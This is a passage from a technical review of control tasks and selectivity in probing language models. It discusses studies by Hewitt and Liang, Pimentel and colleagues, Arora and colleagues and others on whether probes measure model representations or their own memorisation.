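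Hewitt and Liang's default MLP with one hidden layer had a selectivity of only 4.5 on ELMo, but the difference from Starace and colleagues' result is weak evidence about the models. Starace and colleagues trained on between 1,662 and 8,277 sentences per language, compared with Hewitt and Liang's 39,832, and less training data tends to raise selectivity on part of speech. They also trained on the random labels for only as many steps as the real task had taken. If memorising arbitrary labels takes longer than learning tags, this would lower the control score further. They report a control for part of speech but not for their second task, naming the grammatical relation between a word and its head.

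### Several labels for each word

In many languages a single word carries several grammatical features. A Hebrew pronoun, for example, can be third person, singular and feminine. In *A multilabel approach to morphosyntactic probing*, Shapiro, Paullada and Steinert-Threlkeld (2021) trained linear probes to predict all of a word's features at once from multilingual BERT. The correct answer for each word is a row of 35 to 89 ones and zeros, depending on the language.

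For the control, they drew a random row for each word type, one entry at a time. If 4 in 100 training tokens have a feature, each word type gets that feature with probability 0.04. They set a minimum probability of 0.001 so that rare features could appear in the control. They also replaced accuracy with F1, which doesn't count correct predictions that a feature is absent. At the sixth of the model's 12 layers, F1 on the real task ranged from 0.83 to 0.97 across seven languages, and selectivity ranged from 0.29 to 0.64.

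Drawing each entry separately preserves how common each feature is but not how features combine, so a control word can be singular and plural at once. This doesn't matter for a linear probe, which learns each feature independently. An MLP shares its hidden layer between features, so it could use regular combinations in the real task that the control lacks, and its selectivity might then be too high.

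Multilingual BERT also splits many words into pieces, each with its own vector, so Shapiro and colleagues had to combine these vectors to get one per word. Summing them gave about the same F1 as averaging them, but higher selectivity. Selectivity can therefore depend on how the researcher handles the model's output, even though the control labels don't depend on the model.

The probes for each language trained on 800 sentences, but the number of tokens varied threefold. The table shows the highest selectivity at any layer.

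| Language | Training tokens | Highest selectivity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Spanish | 24,345 | 0.38 |
| Afrikaans | 21,160 | 0.34 |
| Croatian | 17,811 | 0.46 |
| Hebrew | 16,061 | 0.50 |
| Korean | 13,177 | 0.69 |
| Finnish | 10,786 | 0.46 |
| Turkish | 8,244 | 0.47 |

(The paper's own table of selectivities lists 9,768 tokens for Turkish, which is the size of the Turkish validation set.)

Shapiro and colleagues conclude that selectivity generally falls as training data grows, except in Korean. The pattern comes almost entirely from Spanish and Afrikaans, since the other four languages lie between 0.46 and 0.50 in no clear order. Afrikaans also has little inflection, which they suggest may make its words easier to memorise. A text that repeats the same word forms gives a probe more training examples of each one and leaves fewer unknown words in the test set. A researcher who knew nothing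 about the languages could still have run this control, but might have attributed the low score for Afrikaans to the model.

### Parse trees

A constituency tree divides a sentence into nested phrases. In *Do Transformers Parse while Predicting the Masked Word?*, Zhao, Panigrahi and colleagues (2023) built such trees from probe predictions. For each pair of neighbouring words, they recorded the depth in the tree of the smallest phrase containing both. The label for word *i* is the depth for words *i* and *i* + 1 minus the depth for words *i* − 1 and *i*. They could reconstruct the tree from these differences.

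Their control gives each word type −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability. Real differences in depth can be larger than 1, so this departs from Hewitt and Liang's rule that the control and the real task share the same outputs. A control with the full range would have had more labels to memorise and might have produced higher selectivities.

Zhao and colleagues trained their main model, a 12-layer RoBERTa, on artificial sentences. A program generated these from an English grammar without regard to meaning, so that the model could not use meaning to guess at structure. The researchers then trained and tested two probes on the Penn Treebank, one linear and the other a neural network with 16 hidden units. Layer 0 is the model's input layer.

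| Layer | Linear, real | Linear, control | Linear, selectivity | Network, real | Network, control | Network, selectivity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 60.6 | 75.8 | −15.2 | 61.6 | 86.1 | −24.5 |
| 1 | 76.0 | 67.7 | 8.3 | 77.1 | 79.3 | −2.2 |
| 6 | 80.3 | 60.8 | 19.5 | 81.5 | 65.3 | 16.2 |
| 9 | 80.1 | 59.5 | 20.6 | 81.0 | 69.3 | 11.7 |
| 12 | 79.9 | 60.8 | 19.1 | 77.6 | 68.7 | 8.9 |

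Layer 0 is a useful test of the control because its vectors carry no information about neighbouring words, so a probe can use little except the word's identity. Selectivity should be poor there, and it is well below zero for both probes. Accuracy on the real task is still about 60 per cent, which on its own might look like evidence of syntax.

### From reading states to changing them

In *CausalGym*, Arora, Jurafsky and Potts (2024) applied the idea to experiments that change a model's internal states. Their 29 tasks consist of pairs of sentence openings, such as "The author near the senators", which should continue with "is", and "The authors near the senators", which should continue with "are". They ran a model on the first opening, replaced part of its internal state with the matching part from a run on the second, and measured whether the model now favoured "are".

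If *f(b)* and *f(s)* are the vectors for the two openings, and *a* is a chosen direction, the new vector is *f(b)* + (*f(s)*·*a* − *f(b)*·*a*)*a*, which differs from *f(b)* only along *a*. The score is the logarithm of an odds ratio, which is the probability of "is" divided by that of "are" before the change, times the probability of "are" divided by that of "is" after it. A score of zero means the change had no effect.

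Arora and colleagues compared seven ways to choose *a*. A linear probe finds *a* by learning to sort the vectors into singular and plural. Distributed alignment search (DAS) adjusts *a* until the change makes the model predict the other word. Since DAS trains on the model's output, it might be flexible enough to make the model predict almost any word, even if the model doesn't use that direction for grammar.

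The 2019 recipe did not fit these tasks exactly because the type of the changed word already determines the label. For example, "author" always goes with "is". Arora and colleagues instead adopted a 2023 design by Wu and colleagues. They kept the two classes but replaced the words to predict with the arbitrary words "dog" and "give", so in a gender task "he" became "dog" and "she" became "give". Hewitt and Liang had done the reverse, keeping the outputs but scrambling which words share one. Selectivity is the effect on the real task minus the effect on the control.

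They ran the comparison on nine sizes of Pythia, a family of models that predict text one word at a time. These are the averages over all tasks for four of them:

| Model size (parameters) | DAS, effect | Probe, effect | DAS, selectivity | Probe, selectivity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 14 million | 3.94 | 1.16 | 1.84 | 1.38 |
| 160 million | 7.93 | 3.13 | 2.93 | 3.27 |
| 1 billion | 10.74 | 3.66 | 3.34 | 4.24 |
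| 6.9 billion | 9.95 | 3.42 | 2.48 | 3.79 |

In the largest model, DAS has nearly three times the effect of the probe but much lower selectivity. The probe is more selective than DAS in every model with at least 160 million parameters. Arora and colleagues conclude that much of DAS's advantage comes from its access to the model's outputs during training.

However, the control treats the two methods differently. Renaming the classes leaves the probe with the same sorting problem, so it should find the same direction, whereas DAS is retrained to produce "dog" and "give". The control therefore measures how far DAS can force an arbitrary answer, but only whether the direction the probe learned for grammar happens to affect two irrelevant words. The probe's selectivity is even higher than its raw effect, which is possible only if some of its changes pushed the control words the wrong way. The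 result is good evidence that DAS is very flexible, but weaker evidence that the probe finds better directions.

### Checking selectivity against other evidence

Researchers were able to run control tasks in all these settings, but this does not show that the scores were right. Some of the studies include a second measure that allows a partial check.

Shapiro and colleagues trained a single probe on six languages together and compared it with separate probes for each language. The joint probe generally had higher selectivity, which suggests that it memorised less. If so, its F1 should drop less on words that were missing from its training data. Its F1 did tend to drop less in Croatian, Finnish, Hebrew and Turkish, but in Afrikaans the drops were about equal, and in Spanish the joint probe mostly had the larger drop. Shapiro and colleagues attribute these exceptions to the larger training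 sets in those two languages. The expected pattern appeared in four of the six languages, which is encouraging but not decisive evidence that selectivity tracks memorisation.

Zhao and colleagues compared selectivity with sensitivity, a probe's score at a given layer minus its score at layer 0. They report that both measures favour the linear probe. For sensitivity, they base this on how well the probes recovered whole trees. The accuracies in the table above don't show this agreement. At layer 6, sensitivity is 19.7 points for the linear probe and 19.9 for the network, while their selectivities differ by 3.3 points.

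The second measure for DAS uses an untrained model. Arora and colleagues found that DAS had an effect even in a one-billion-parameter Pythia with random initial weights, which cannot have learned any grammar. This supports the conclusion from the control task that DAS can create much of the effect it measures.

A harder test is whether probe scores predict how well a model handles grammar. *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* tested this in 32 models, using three probes for syntax trees and BLiMP, a benchmark of closely matched sentence pairs in which a model should prefer the grammatical sentence. None of the probes significantly predicted overall BLiMP performance. Among the individual phenomena, only anaphor agreement (matching "herself" or "themselves" to the right noun) correlated significantly with probe scores, and a control probe with no syntactic content fit about as well. The comparison used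 probe accuracy, not selectivity, so it leaves open whether more selective probes would predict the models' behaviour better.

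## The view that every task needs its own control

A researcher can generate random labels for any task, but whether they make a useful control depends on what they are assigned to. The 2019 method assigns them to word types, so the control score shows how well a probe could do by recognising words and remembering their labels. If the real task has a different shortcut, that score does not measure it. On this view, the designer must first identify the shortcut and then assign random labels to the feature it relies on.

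Hewitt and Liang give this view some support. They define each control task in reference to a single linguistic task and want it to measure a probe's expressivity with respect to that task. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* left control tasks out for news topics because such tasks define a behaviour for each word, not for a whole article. Names are also difficult because one name can span several words. If "New" and "York" got separate random labels, "New" could become a person and "York" an organisation.

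### What the designer has to know

Building a control might require knowing the model's weights, its architecture, the task's label set, or the likely shortcut. The table shows what the 2019 recipe and each kind of control data from Ma and colleagues require.

| Knowledge | 2019 recipe | Random word substitution | Random label matching |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model's weights | None | None | None |
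| Architecture | None, if the model gives a vector for each word | Attention heads, as used | Attention heads, as used |
| Label set | The possible outputs and roughly how common they are | Annotated relations, other forms of each word, and a grammar checker | Annotated relations, including those to exclude |
| Likely shortcut | Word identity | Words that often occur together | Links between words that have no syntactic relation |

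The first view is right that none of the three requires the designer to inspect the model's weights, although the researcher must be able to run the model and read its internal states.

Hewitt and Liang designed their 2019 recipe to control for one shortcut, word identity. The recipe seems to need no knowledge of the shortcut only because they had already chosen it. Anyone who reuses the recipe also adopts their assumption that word identity is the main danger. That assumption is reasonable for part of speech and for most tasks that label single words.

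The 2023 control data require more knowledge of the language. Random word substitution works only if a word changes its form along with its part of speech. It can't turn the verb "love" into the noun "love", because the sentence would stay the same. Many languages have fewer such changes of form than English, and the method also needs a grammar checker for the language. Random label matching avoids both problems but still needs annotations to exclude pairs that are related.

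The corrupted sentences are ordinary text, which any language model can process. The dependence on architecture comes from the four scoring methods, which all use attention heads. Ma and colleagues restricted themselves to attention because they think results from different families of probing methods cannot be meaningfully compared. A researcher who scored another component on the same sentences would therefore need new evidence that the controls improve its ranking.

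### The control ceiling

The control ceiling shows how much a control task could reveal about memorisation. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* describes the best possible solver for a 2019 control task as a lookup table with no learned parameters. The solver returns the label a word type had in the training data, or the most common training label if the word type did not occur there.

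Let *r* be the share of held-out items whose type occurred in training, and let *c* be the accuracy of guessing on the others. The solver then scores *r* + (1 − *r*)*c*, which is the ceiling.

A probe that memorises nothing scores about *c*. Subtracting this from the ceiling leaves *r*(1 − *c*), the range within which the control score can vary with the probe's ability to memorise. Here are two cases with illustrative numbers:

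| | Tagging words | Classifying sentences that never repeat |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share of types seen in training, *r* | 0.97 | 0 |
| Chance, *c* | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| Ceiling, *r* + (1 − *r*)*c* | 0.97 + 0.03 × 0.10 = 0.973 | 0 + 1 × 0.25 = 0.25 |
| Range for memorisation, *r*(1 − *c*) | 0.873 | 0 |

In the tagging case, a probe with 97 per cent accuracy on the real task could have a selectivity from about 0 to 87 points. The control score distinguishes probes that memorise easily from those that don't.

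In the sentence case, every probe scores about 25 per cent on the control, whether it is a small linear classifier or a large neural network. Selectivity is therefore just accuracy above chance, so a probe with 90 per cent accuracy on the real task has a selectivity of 65 points. Suppose the task is to sort news sentences into four topics. One probe recognises a few telltale words, such as "striker" in a football report, while another relies on a more general representation of the topic. If both get 90 per cent right, both have a selectivity of 65 points, so the control doesn't distinguish them. The telltale words don't help the first probe on the control task because they have no consistent labels there.

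So a designer can run a control on sentences, but randomly relabelling them in the ordinary way does not measure memorisation. A more informative control would need a type that recurs. The designer could pick one keyword from each sentence and give sentences with the same keyword the same random label. Then *r* would be high again, but only because the designer had guessed that keywords were the shortcut.

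Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, redefined the type in this way. They probed Pythia models for 12 properties, including several statistics about how often words occur and follow one another, where "words" are the model's tokens and may be pieces of words. They assigned a random control value to each word for statistics about single words, to each pair of previous and current words for statistics about pairs, and to each triple for statistics about triples. The real answer for a pair is a fixed number, so a probe could memorise the answer for each pair, and a control based on single words would not detect this.

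The redefinition also lowers *r*, because triples repeat less often than single words. Wang and colleagues score these probes with *R*², which is 1 for perfect predictions and about 0 for always predicting the average. If a triple keeps the same random value throughout the data, the highest control score a probe can expect is roughly *r*. If 90 per cent of words but only 40 per cent of triples were repeated from training, the ceilings would be about 0.9 and 0.4. Selectivity could then be higher for triples just because the probe had less opportunity to memorise them, so a comparison between the tasks would need to account for *r*.

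### Labels for types and labels for examples

The control ceiling also depends on whether each type or each example gets a random label. If each occurrence of "dog" has its own random label, remembering "dog" from training doesn't help on held-out sentences. This is equivalent to setting *r* to 0, so the ceiling falls to chance.

Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues used random labels for single examples for a different purpose, to show in 2017 that neural networks can fit pure noise in their training data. That result depends on training accuracy, because held-out accuracy must stay at chance. Hewitt and Liang, who randomise by type, distinguish their tasks from this work by this difference in held-out accuracy.

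A short definition can easily obscure this distinction. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write that a control task "assigns random labels to inputs" to break the link between a model's activations and the property. The definition doesn't mention word types, so a reader could take an input to be a word type and reproduce the 2019 recipe, or take it to be a single occurrence and build a control on which the highest achievable accuracy is chance.

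The two readings give very different results. On ELMo, the linear probe and the MLP with one hidden layer reached 97.2 and 97.3 per cent accuracy on real tags, with selectivities of 26.0 and 4.5. If each token had a separate random label, with chance at 10 per cent, both selectivities would be about 87, and the difference reported in the 2019 paper would disappear. Barez and colleagues interpret high selectivity as a sign that the representation encodes the property. That inference fails with labels for single examples, because even a probe that only memorized each word's most common tag, and so got about 90 per cent right, would have a selectivity of about 80.

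When sentences never repeat, the two kinds of label are the same, because each sentence is the only example of its type. This may be one reason why researchers overlook the distinction. A researcher who moves from words to sentences can follow the procedure faithfully and still get a control that can't detect memorisation.

*Learning to Look at the Other Side* (2025) studies word meaning in BERT and versions of Sheared-Llama. Its appendix on the probe's effectiveness describes each control label as "randomly sampled", which could mean one label per word type or one per example. Accuracy was much lower on the control than on the real task in all five tasks, and the paper concludes that the probes were highly selective. This is evidence against memorisation if each word type had one label, but if each example had its own label, a low control score was inevitable.

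A separate appendix reports a more direct test of word identity that uses no random labels. When the model is given the probed words without their surrounding sentences, the probe does significantly worse than with the full context. A probe that relied on word identity alone should do about as well either way, so context contributes to the result, although some of the accuracy could still come from memorised words.

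### Counting letters

*From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (Datta, Marreddy and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest argument against using control tasks in a particular setting. It investigates why language models struggle to give the number of times a letter occurs in a word. For each letter, the researchers trained a linear probe to predict the count from the internal states of LLaMA, Qwen and Gemma models. They sampled 1,000 Wiktionary words containing the letter once, 1,000 containing it twice, and so on until too few words were available, then added 1,000 words without the letter.

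At the last token of the word, the probes were more than 80 per cent accurate in most layers of every model. The accuracy of the models' own answers was close to the 33 per cent expected from guessing among one, two and three. Datta and colleagues infer that the models represent the correct count but suppress it in their last layers. This inference depends on the probes reading the count from the model instead of obtaining it some other way.

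They give three main reasons for not using control tasks:

- No word or token type from the training data appears in the validation or test data, so a memorised list of words and counts is no help.
- The count depends on spelling, which a token's identity number does not reveal.
- The probe is a single linear layer without a bias term, the simplest design available.

The argument from separate word lists is correct on this narrow point. With no shared types, *r* is 0 and the 2019 control could only score at chance, so running it would add nothing. Datta and colleagues overstate the case when they say that Hewitt and Liang acknowledged this precaution as valid. The 2019 paper mentions careful task design in a clause about existing practice, then says that a powerful enough probe could "even so" learn any task from a representation that keeps all the information in its input.

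Separate training and test lists can also contain different forms of the same word. Wiktionary has separate entries for plurals and other inflected forms, so "apple" could be in the training set and "apples" in the test set. Both have the same number of *p*s, so if their vectors are similar, a probe can get "apples" right by memorizing the answer for "apple". The same could happen with tokens that differ only in a capital letter or a leading space. Keeping all forms of a word in the same set would prevent this.

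Linear probes can also memorise labels. Hewitt and Liang's default linear probe got 71.2 per cent of the arbitrary part-of-speech labels right. A linear classifier on vectors of *d* numbers can fit any labelling of *d* examples if their vectors are linearly independent, and in models of this size *d* is typically two to four thousand. For a letter with counts from zero to three, the training set contains about 2,800 words (70 per cent of 4,000). The probe may therefore be able to memorise much of its training data, but this does not help it on the test set because the training and test word lists are separate.

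Even a simple probe might do the counting itself. Suppose a word's vector records whether each position holds a *p*. A linear probe can count the *p*s by adding up those features. High accuracy would then show that the vector contains the spelling in a convenient form, but not that the model had computed the total.

The argument from spelling rules out one shortcut, an arbitrary link between a token's number and its count, but not others. Word length is another possible shortcut, since longer words have more room for any given letter. As a rough illustration, if each letter of a word had a 10 per cent chance of being an *e*, a five-letter word would contain exactly three *e*s less than 1 per cent of the time, and a 15-letter word about 13 per cent of the time. Datta and colleagues balanced their sample by count but not by length, so a probe that could read only a word's length should still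 beat chance.

A researcher could assign a random label to each word length, so that every five-letter word gets the label 2, every six-letter word 0, and every seven-letter word 3. Almost every length in the test set would also occur in training, so the ceiling on accuracy would be close to 1 even though the training and test words don't overlap. A high score would show that the probe can recover length from the vector and attach labels to it.

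A low score on the control would be harder to interpret. Longer words tend to have higher counts on the real task, which is a trend a linear probe can easily use, but the control's labels jump up and down as length increases. If the model represents length along a single direction, a linear probe can't follow those jumps, so it could fail the control while still using length on the real task. Word identity doesn't raise this problem because word types have no natural order.

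Two simpler checks would be more informative about the effect of word length. One is to measure how accurate it is to predict the most common count for each length. The other is to choose words so that every count has the same mix of lengths, which removes the shortcut from the data. Length alone is unlikely to explain accuracy above 80 per cent, because words of the same length vary widely in how often they contain a particular letter. But it could explain part of the accuracy, and the 2019 control would not detect this.

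### A default control as a minimum check

Someone who favours the general recipe can accept most of this and still argue for running it by default. It takes little work and can expose a problem even when the researcher has no theory about shortcuts. If a probe does nearly as well on arbitrary labels for word types as on the real ones, its accuracy is weak evidence about the model, whatever other shortcuts exist. Barez and colleagues similarly recommend that probing studies include a control-task baseline, along with simple probes and tests of whether the model uses the information.

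This reply is convincing for tasks that label single words. A probe could plausibly use word identity as a shortcut to the type of a name or the meaning of a noun, as well as to part of speech, so the recipe can extend beyond syntax. Low selectivity suggests that the probe may be using this shortcut, but high selectivity rules out only this shortcut, and only if *r* was large enough for memorisation to show.

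Even for whole sentences, the default control has a smaller use, which is to detect a fault in how the researcher split the data. If each distinct sentence gets one random label, the score should be at chance. With *c* = 0.25, a clear rise to 0.40 would mean that at least 20 per cent of the held-out sentences had copies in the training data, since (0.40 − 0.25) / (1 − 0.25) = 0.20. This result would reveal nothing about keywords or length.

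Requiring a tailored control also has a practical weakness, because researchers can randomise labels only over shortcuts they have thought of. The African-languages study used random-model baselines for names and news topics, which do not require anyone to name a shortcut in advance. For news topics, it averaged the outputs of an untrained LSTM over each article. A probe on those averages can still pick up telltale words, so its score roughly indicates how well such words predict the topic without any learned knowledge of language. But the ELMo experiments showed that an untrained network can make word identity easier to recover than a trained one does, so this baseline may overstate how much the probe gains from telltale words in the trained model.

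## The view that control tasks do not isolate the probe

Default and tailored controls both assume that no model can have learned arbitrary labels, so any accuracy on them must come from the probe. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* relies on this assumption when it claims that selectivity "isolates the contribution of model-encoded linguistic knowledge to probe performance". Some researchers doubt this even for part-of-speech tags, where the 2019 method fits best. If they are right, the method will have the same fault when applied to new tasks or architectures.

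### Ambiguous words and memorised ones

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, by Tiago Pimentel and five co-authors, objects that control tasks bear little resemblance to natural language. A word such as "love" has the same label in every sentence of a control task, so a lookup table that ignores context is the best possible solution.

Real tags can also often be predicted from the word alone. Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues (2020), in *Pareto Probing*, tested a dictionary lookup on real labels in five languages. It got between 72 per cent (Marathi) and 87 per cent (Finnish) of part-of-speech tags right, and between 58 and 68 per cent of the labels for relations between words. So the control resembles the real task for most words, but not for the ambiguous ones, which are the most informative about how a model uses context.

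Hewitt and Liang deliberately left context out of their 2019 control task. But as Zhang and Bowman suspected, a probe can also memorise combinations of words, for example that "love" after "they" is a verb, and the control does not measure this.

A newer kind of control has the same ambiguity. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict which internal states from a model's written reasoning will succeed when patched (copied into another run). States from early positions succeed more often, so a probe can use position as a shortcut. One control shuffles the real labels among the states at each position, which preserves each position's success rate but removes any other link between states and labels. Probes are scored by AUROC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. All 50 probes at the main layers beat this control,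 by an average of 0.284 for LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

For parts of speech, the equivalent control would shuffle the real tags among the tokens of each word type. "Love" would still be tagged as a noun or a verb as often as before, but its context would no longer show which. The difference between the probe's scores on the real and shuffled tags would estimate what context contributes. This control would not measure how well the probe can memorise arbitrary labels, so it would supplement the 2019 control rather than replace it.

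The critics also question penalising memorisation, since knowing a language includes having learned its words. This objection is weaker, because a probe that memorises from its training labels that "dog" is a noun reveals nothing about ELMo or BERT by doing so.

### Mutual information and strong probes

The critics' main argument starts from a definition. They propose that probing should estimate the mutual information between a property *T* and a representation *R*, which is the amount by which *R* reduces uncertainty about *T*:

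*I(T; R)* = *H(T)* − *H(T | R)*

*H(T)* is the uncertainty about a word's tag, in bits, before anyone sees the word's vector. *H(T | R)* is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. Nobody can compute *H(T | R)* directly, but a probe's average loss (its cross-entropy) gives an upper limit on it. The loss equals *H(T | R)* plus the KL divergence between the true probabilities and the probe's, which is never negative.

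Suppose *H(T)* is 3.6 bits, a linear probe has a loss of 0.5, and an MLP has a loss of 0.3. The representation then carries at least 3.1 bits about the tag according to the linear probe, and at least 3.3 according to the MLP. The probe with the lower loss always gives the tighter estimate, so this definition gives no reason to prefer a weak probe. The critics conclude that Hewitt and Liang posed a false dichotomy when they asked whether a representation encodes a property or the probe has learned the task.

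Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, defend the question by rearranging the same equation:

loss = *H(T)* − *I(T; R)* + KL

Since *H(T)* is fixed, a low loss can come from an informative representation or from a probe that fits closely. If *H(T)* is 3.6 bits, the loss is 0.5 when the representation carries 3.2 bits and the probe penalty is 0.1, but also when the representation carries 3.3 bits and the penalty is 0.2. The penalty can't be computed either, so the loss alone doesn't distinguish the two cases.

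BERT almost certainly never gives two different sentences the same vectors, so in principle someone could recover the sentence from them. Under the critics' definition, the vectors then carry exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence does. The same is true of any network that keeps its inputs distinct, even one with random weights. The critics acknowledge this awkward consequence, writing that under their definition, looking for syntax in such vectors is "nonsensical".

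Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, conclude instead that mutual information is the wrong quantity to measure. An encrypted document has the same mutual information with its topic as the readable version, but the readable version is far more useful. They measure usable information, which replaces *H(T | R)* with the lowest loss that any probe in a chosen family can reach. Choosing a family, such as linear probes, then amounts to a hypothesis about how the model stores the property.

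Three of the six critics soon revised their own position too. In *Pareto Probing*, Pimentel and colleagues accept that accuracy alone is no guide to a representation, and add that simplicity alone is no better. For the simplest probes, the best representation is a one-hot code, which gives each word type its own slot and contains no grammar. They therefore compare representations by plotting accuracy against complexity for many probes. One of their complexity measures is how well a probe memorises shuffled labels for single tokens, scored on the training data, where accuracy on such labels does measure memorisation.

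The plots for part-of-speech tagging gave strange results. When complexity was measured by the size of a linear probe's weights, context-free vectors beat BERT at every level of complexity in Basque, Finnish and Turkish. Full dependency parsing separated the representations better. In English, BERT's summary score for the trade-off was 0.57, compared with 0.40 for fastText's context-free vectors. BERT also led in every other language except Marathi. Pimentel and colleagues attribute the earlier results to the easy tasks. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) still describes the preference for simple probes as disputed.

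### Control functions

The critics agree with Hewitt and Liang that probing needs a baseline. Their own baseline, the control function, keeps the real labels and removes information from the representation. If *c(R)* is the reduced representation, the information gain is

*G(T, R, c)* = *I(T; R)* − *I(T; c(R))* = *H(T | c(R))* − *H(T | R)*

In their experiments, *c* replaces a word's BERT vector with a context-free vector for the same word type, so the gain is what context adds to word identity. For each estimate, they trained 50 MLPs with randomly chosen settings, kept the one with the lowest validation loss, and measured its test loss.

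They ran this on multilingual BERT in eleven languages. Here are five of them, with fastText as the control and all figures in bits:

| Language | Tag uncertainty, *H(T)* | Left after fastText | Left after BERT | Gain, part of speech | Gain, relation labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| English | 3.61 | 0.39 | 0.23 | 0.16 | 0.55 |
| Korean | 3.04 | 0.60 | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.36 |
| Urdu | 3.23 | 0.41 | 0.32 | 0.09 | 0.30 |
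| Basque | 3.17 | 0.29 | 0.36 | −0.06 | 0.13 |
| Turkish | 3.03 | 0.23 | 0.36 | −0.13 | 0.05 |

For part of speech, the gain was positive in only five of the eleven languages. For relation labels it was positive in all of them, but never above about 12 per cent of *H(T)*. The critics conclude from this that BERT encodes little more syntax than a simple baseline. That conclusion depends on measuring the gain against *H(T)*, most of which word identity already accounts for. A fairer comparison is with the uncertainty that fastText leaves. In English, BERT removes 41 per cent of that uncertainty for part of speech and 55 per cent for relation labels.

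The negative gains are impossible in theory, because discarding information can't make a tag easier to predict. They arise because the probe on BERT falls further short of the ideal than the probe on fastText does. So even deep probes, chosen from 50 candidates, measure both how much information there is and how easily they can extract it. The critics admit this and call for a proper definition of ease of extraction, but don't attempt one.

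Conditional probing corrects one flaw in this kind of subtraction. Imagine a representation that encodes a word's part of speech only where the word itself leaves it open. It would score below a context-free baseline, since most words are unambiguous, even though it contains exactly what the baseline lacks. Hewitt and colleagues therefore give one probe the baseline *B* together with the representation, give another probe *B* alone, and subtract:

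score of [*B*; *R*] − score of [*B*; **0**]

The **0** is a vector of zeros that fills the empty half of the input. With this method, the lead of ELMo's first layer over its second on coarse part-of-speech tags shrank from 0.04 bits to 0.02. This supports the suspicion behind the 2019 layer comparison that part of the first layer's advantage comes from word identity that the probe can read.

### How close the two controls are

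Zhu and Rudzicz argue that control tasks and control functions are nearly equivalent. They measure both with losses instead of accuracies, and write KL for the penalty on the real task and KL*c* for the penalty on the control. The control task then estimates *I(T; R)* with an error of KL − KL*c* plus a constant, and the control function estimates the gain with the same error without the constant. *Probing Classifiers*, a widely used review by Belinkov, accordingly calls the two criteria "almost equivalent, both theoretically and empirically".

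Neither the theory nor the evidence supports so strong a conclusion. The proof assumes that the control labels are independent of the representation, which would be true if every token had its own random label. In the 2019 recipe, the word type determines the label, and the word type can usually be recovered from the representation. If the labels were independent, no probe could beat guessing on the control task, yet even the linear probe on ELMo easily beat it. The appendix to the proof also treats KL*c* as irrelevant to the choice of probe, but in the 2019 recipe it is the quantity of interest, because it reflects how badly a probe memorises.

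Zhu and Rudzicz ranked probes on multilingual BERT by selectivity and by gain, across more than 10,000 settings. The rank correlations between the two criteria were 0.16 in English, 0.09 in French and 0.14 in Spanish. They describe this as high agreement because it matches how well each criterion agrees with itself when they switch between accuracy and loss, but those correlations are also weak, ranging from 0.06 to 0.18. The two criteria did lead to similar practical advice: smaller probes are usually better, a little weight decay helps, and stopping training very early hurts.

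The two controls are better seen as measures of different things. A control task estimates how easily a probe could have memorised its answers, and a control function estimates what the representation adds to something simpler. *Excess Separability* (2026), which looks for signs that a model saw benchmark questions during training, requires a version of each. Its control task uses random labels, and its control function is the best classifier that uses only surface differences between the two sets of questions.

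### A prompt in place of a probe

*Probing via Prompting* (Li, Cotterell and Sachan, 2022) reports a case where the control task's results contradict those of another test of the same probes. It replaces the classifier with a prompt. GPT-2 small, a Transformer with 117 million parameters, reads a sentence, a separator and then the word to be labeled, and its next prediction serves as the label. Training leaves GPT-2's weights fixed and adjusts only a prefix of 200 artificial tokens (20 for tasks that involve two stretches of text).

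They compared the prompt with a linear probe and an MLP, both on the trained GPT-2 and on a copy with randomly reset parameters. On the random model, the prompt did exactly as well as always guessing the most common label on three of the five tasks, and barely better on the other two. The linear probe and the MLP beat that guess on the random model on every task except coreference, so by this test the prompt learns the least on its own.

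They also ran the 2019 control task for part of speech. The last row of the table is the score from always guessing the most common label.

| Model and method | Real tags | Control tags | Selectivity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trained, prompt | 94.28 | 74.48 | 19.80 |
| Trained, MLP | 94.01 | 69.58 | 24.43 |
| Trained, linear | 89.56 | 48.75 | 40.81 |
| Reset, prompt | 13.14 | 7.66 | 5.48 |
| Reset, MLP | 47.89 | 45.71 | 2.18 |
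| Reset, linear | 38.84 | 35.76 | 3.08 |
| Most common label | 12.58 | 6.58 | 6.00 |

On the trained model, the prompt now looks the least selective of the three. Li and colleagues trace the contradiction to the assumption that control accuracy comes only from the probe. If that were true, control accuracy should be about the same for any representation, but switching to the reset model lowered it by 67 points for the prompt, 24 for the MLP and 13 for the linear probe.

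The result refutes that assumption, but it doesn't rule out memorisation by the prompt. GPT-2 can't have learned the random tags before the experiment, and its weights did not change, so the prompt's 74 per cent accuracy on them must come from the trained prefix. The prompt can evidently memorise a good deal when the model is pretrained. Li and colleagues suggest that a prefix works by steering the trained layers, and that noise in a reset model prevents this. If so, testing on a reset model underestimates what the prompt can learn, and the two tests disagree because they measure learning under different conditions.

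The probing methods being compared also differ in their inputs. The prompt repeats the target word just before GPT-2 answers, which should make the word easy to identify. The linear probe uses only the last layer, while the MLP uses a weighted mixture of all 12. Some of the differences in control accuracy may therefore come from the inputs.

(The selectivities on the reset model mean very little. Always guessing the most common label has a selectivity of 6.00, higher than any of the three methods, simply because the most common real tag is more frequent than the most common control tag.)

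### Word identity as part of the score

Hewitt and Liang had partly anticipated this finding. They write that only the probe itself can learn a control task, but they also compare probes to craftspeople, whose work depends on their materials as well as their skill. Their comparison of ELMo's layers uses selectivity in this way, applying the same probe to different representations. The two statements are compatible because a probe has to learn the arbitrary label from its own training data, but can't attach that label to a word it can't identify from the vector.

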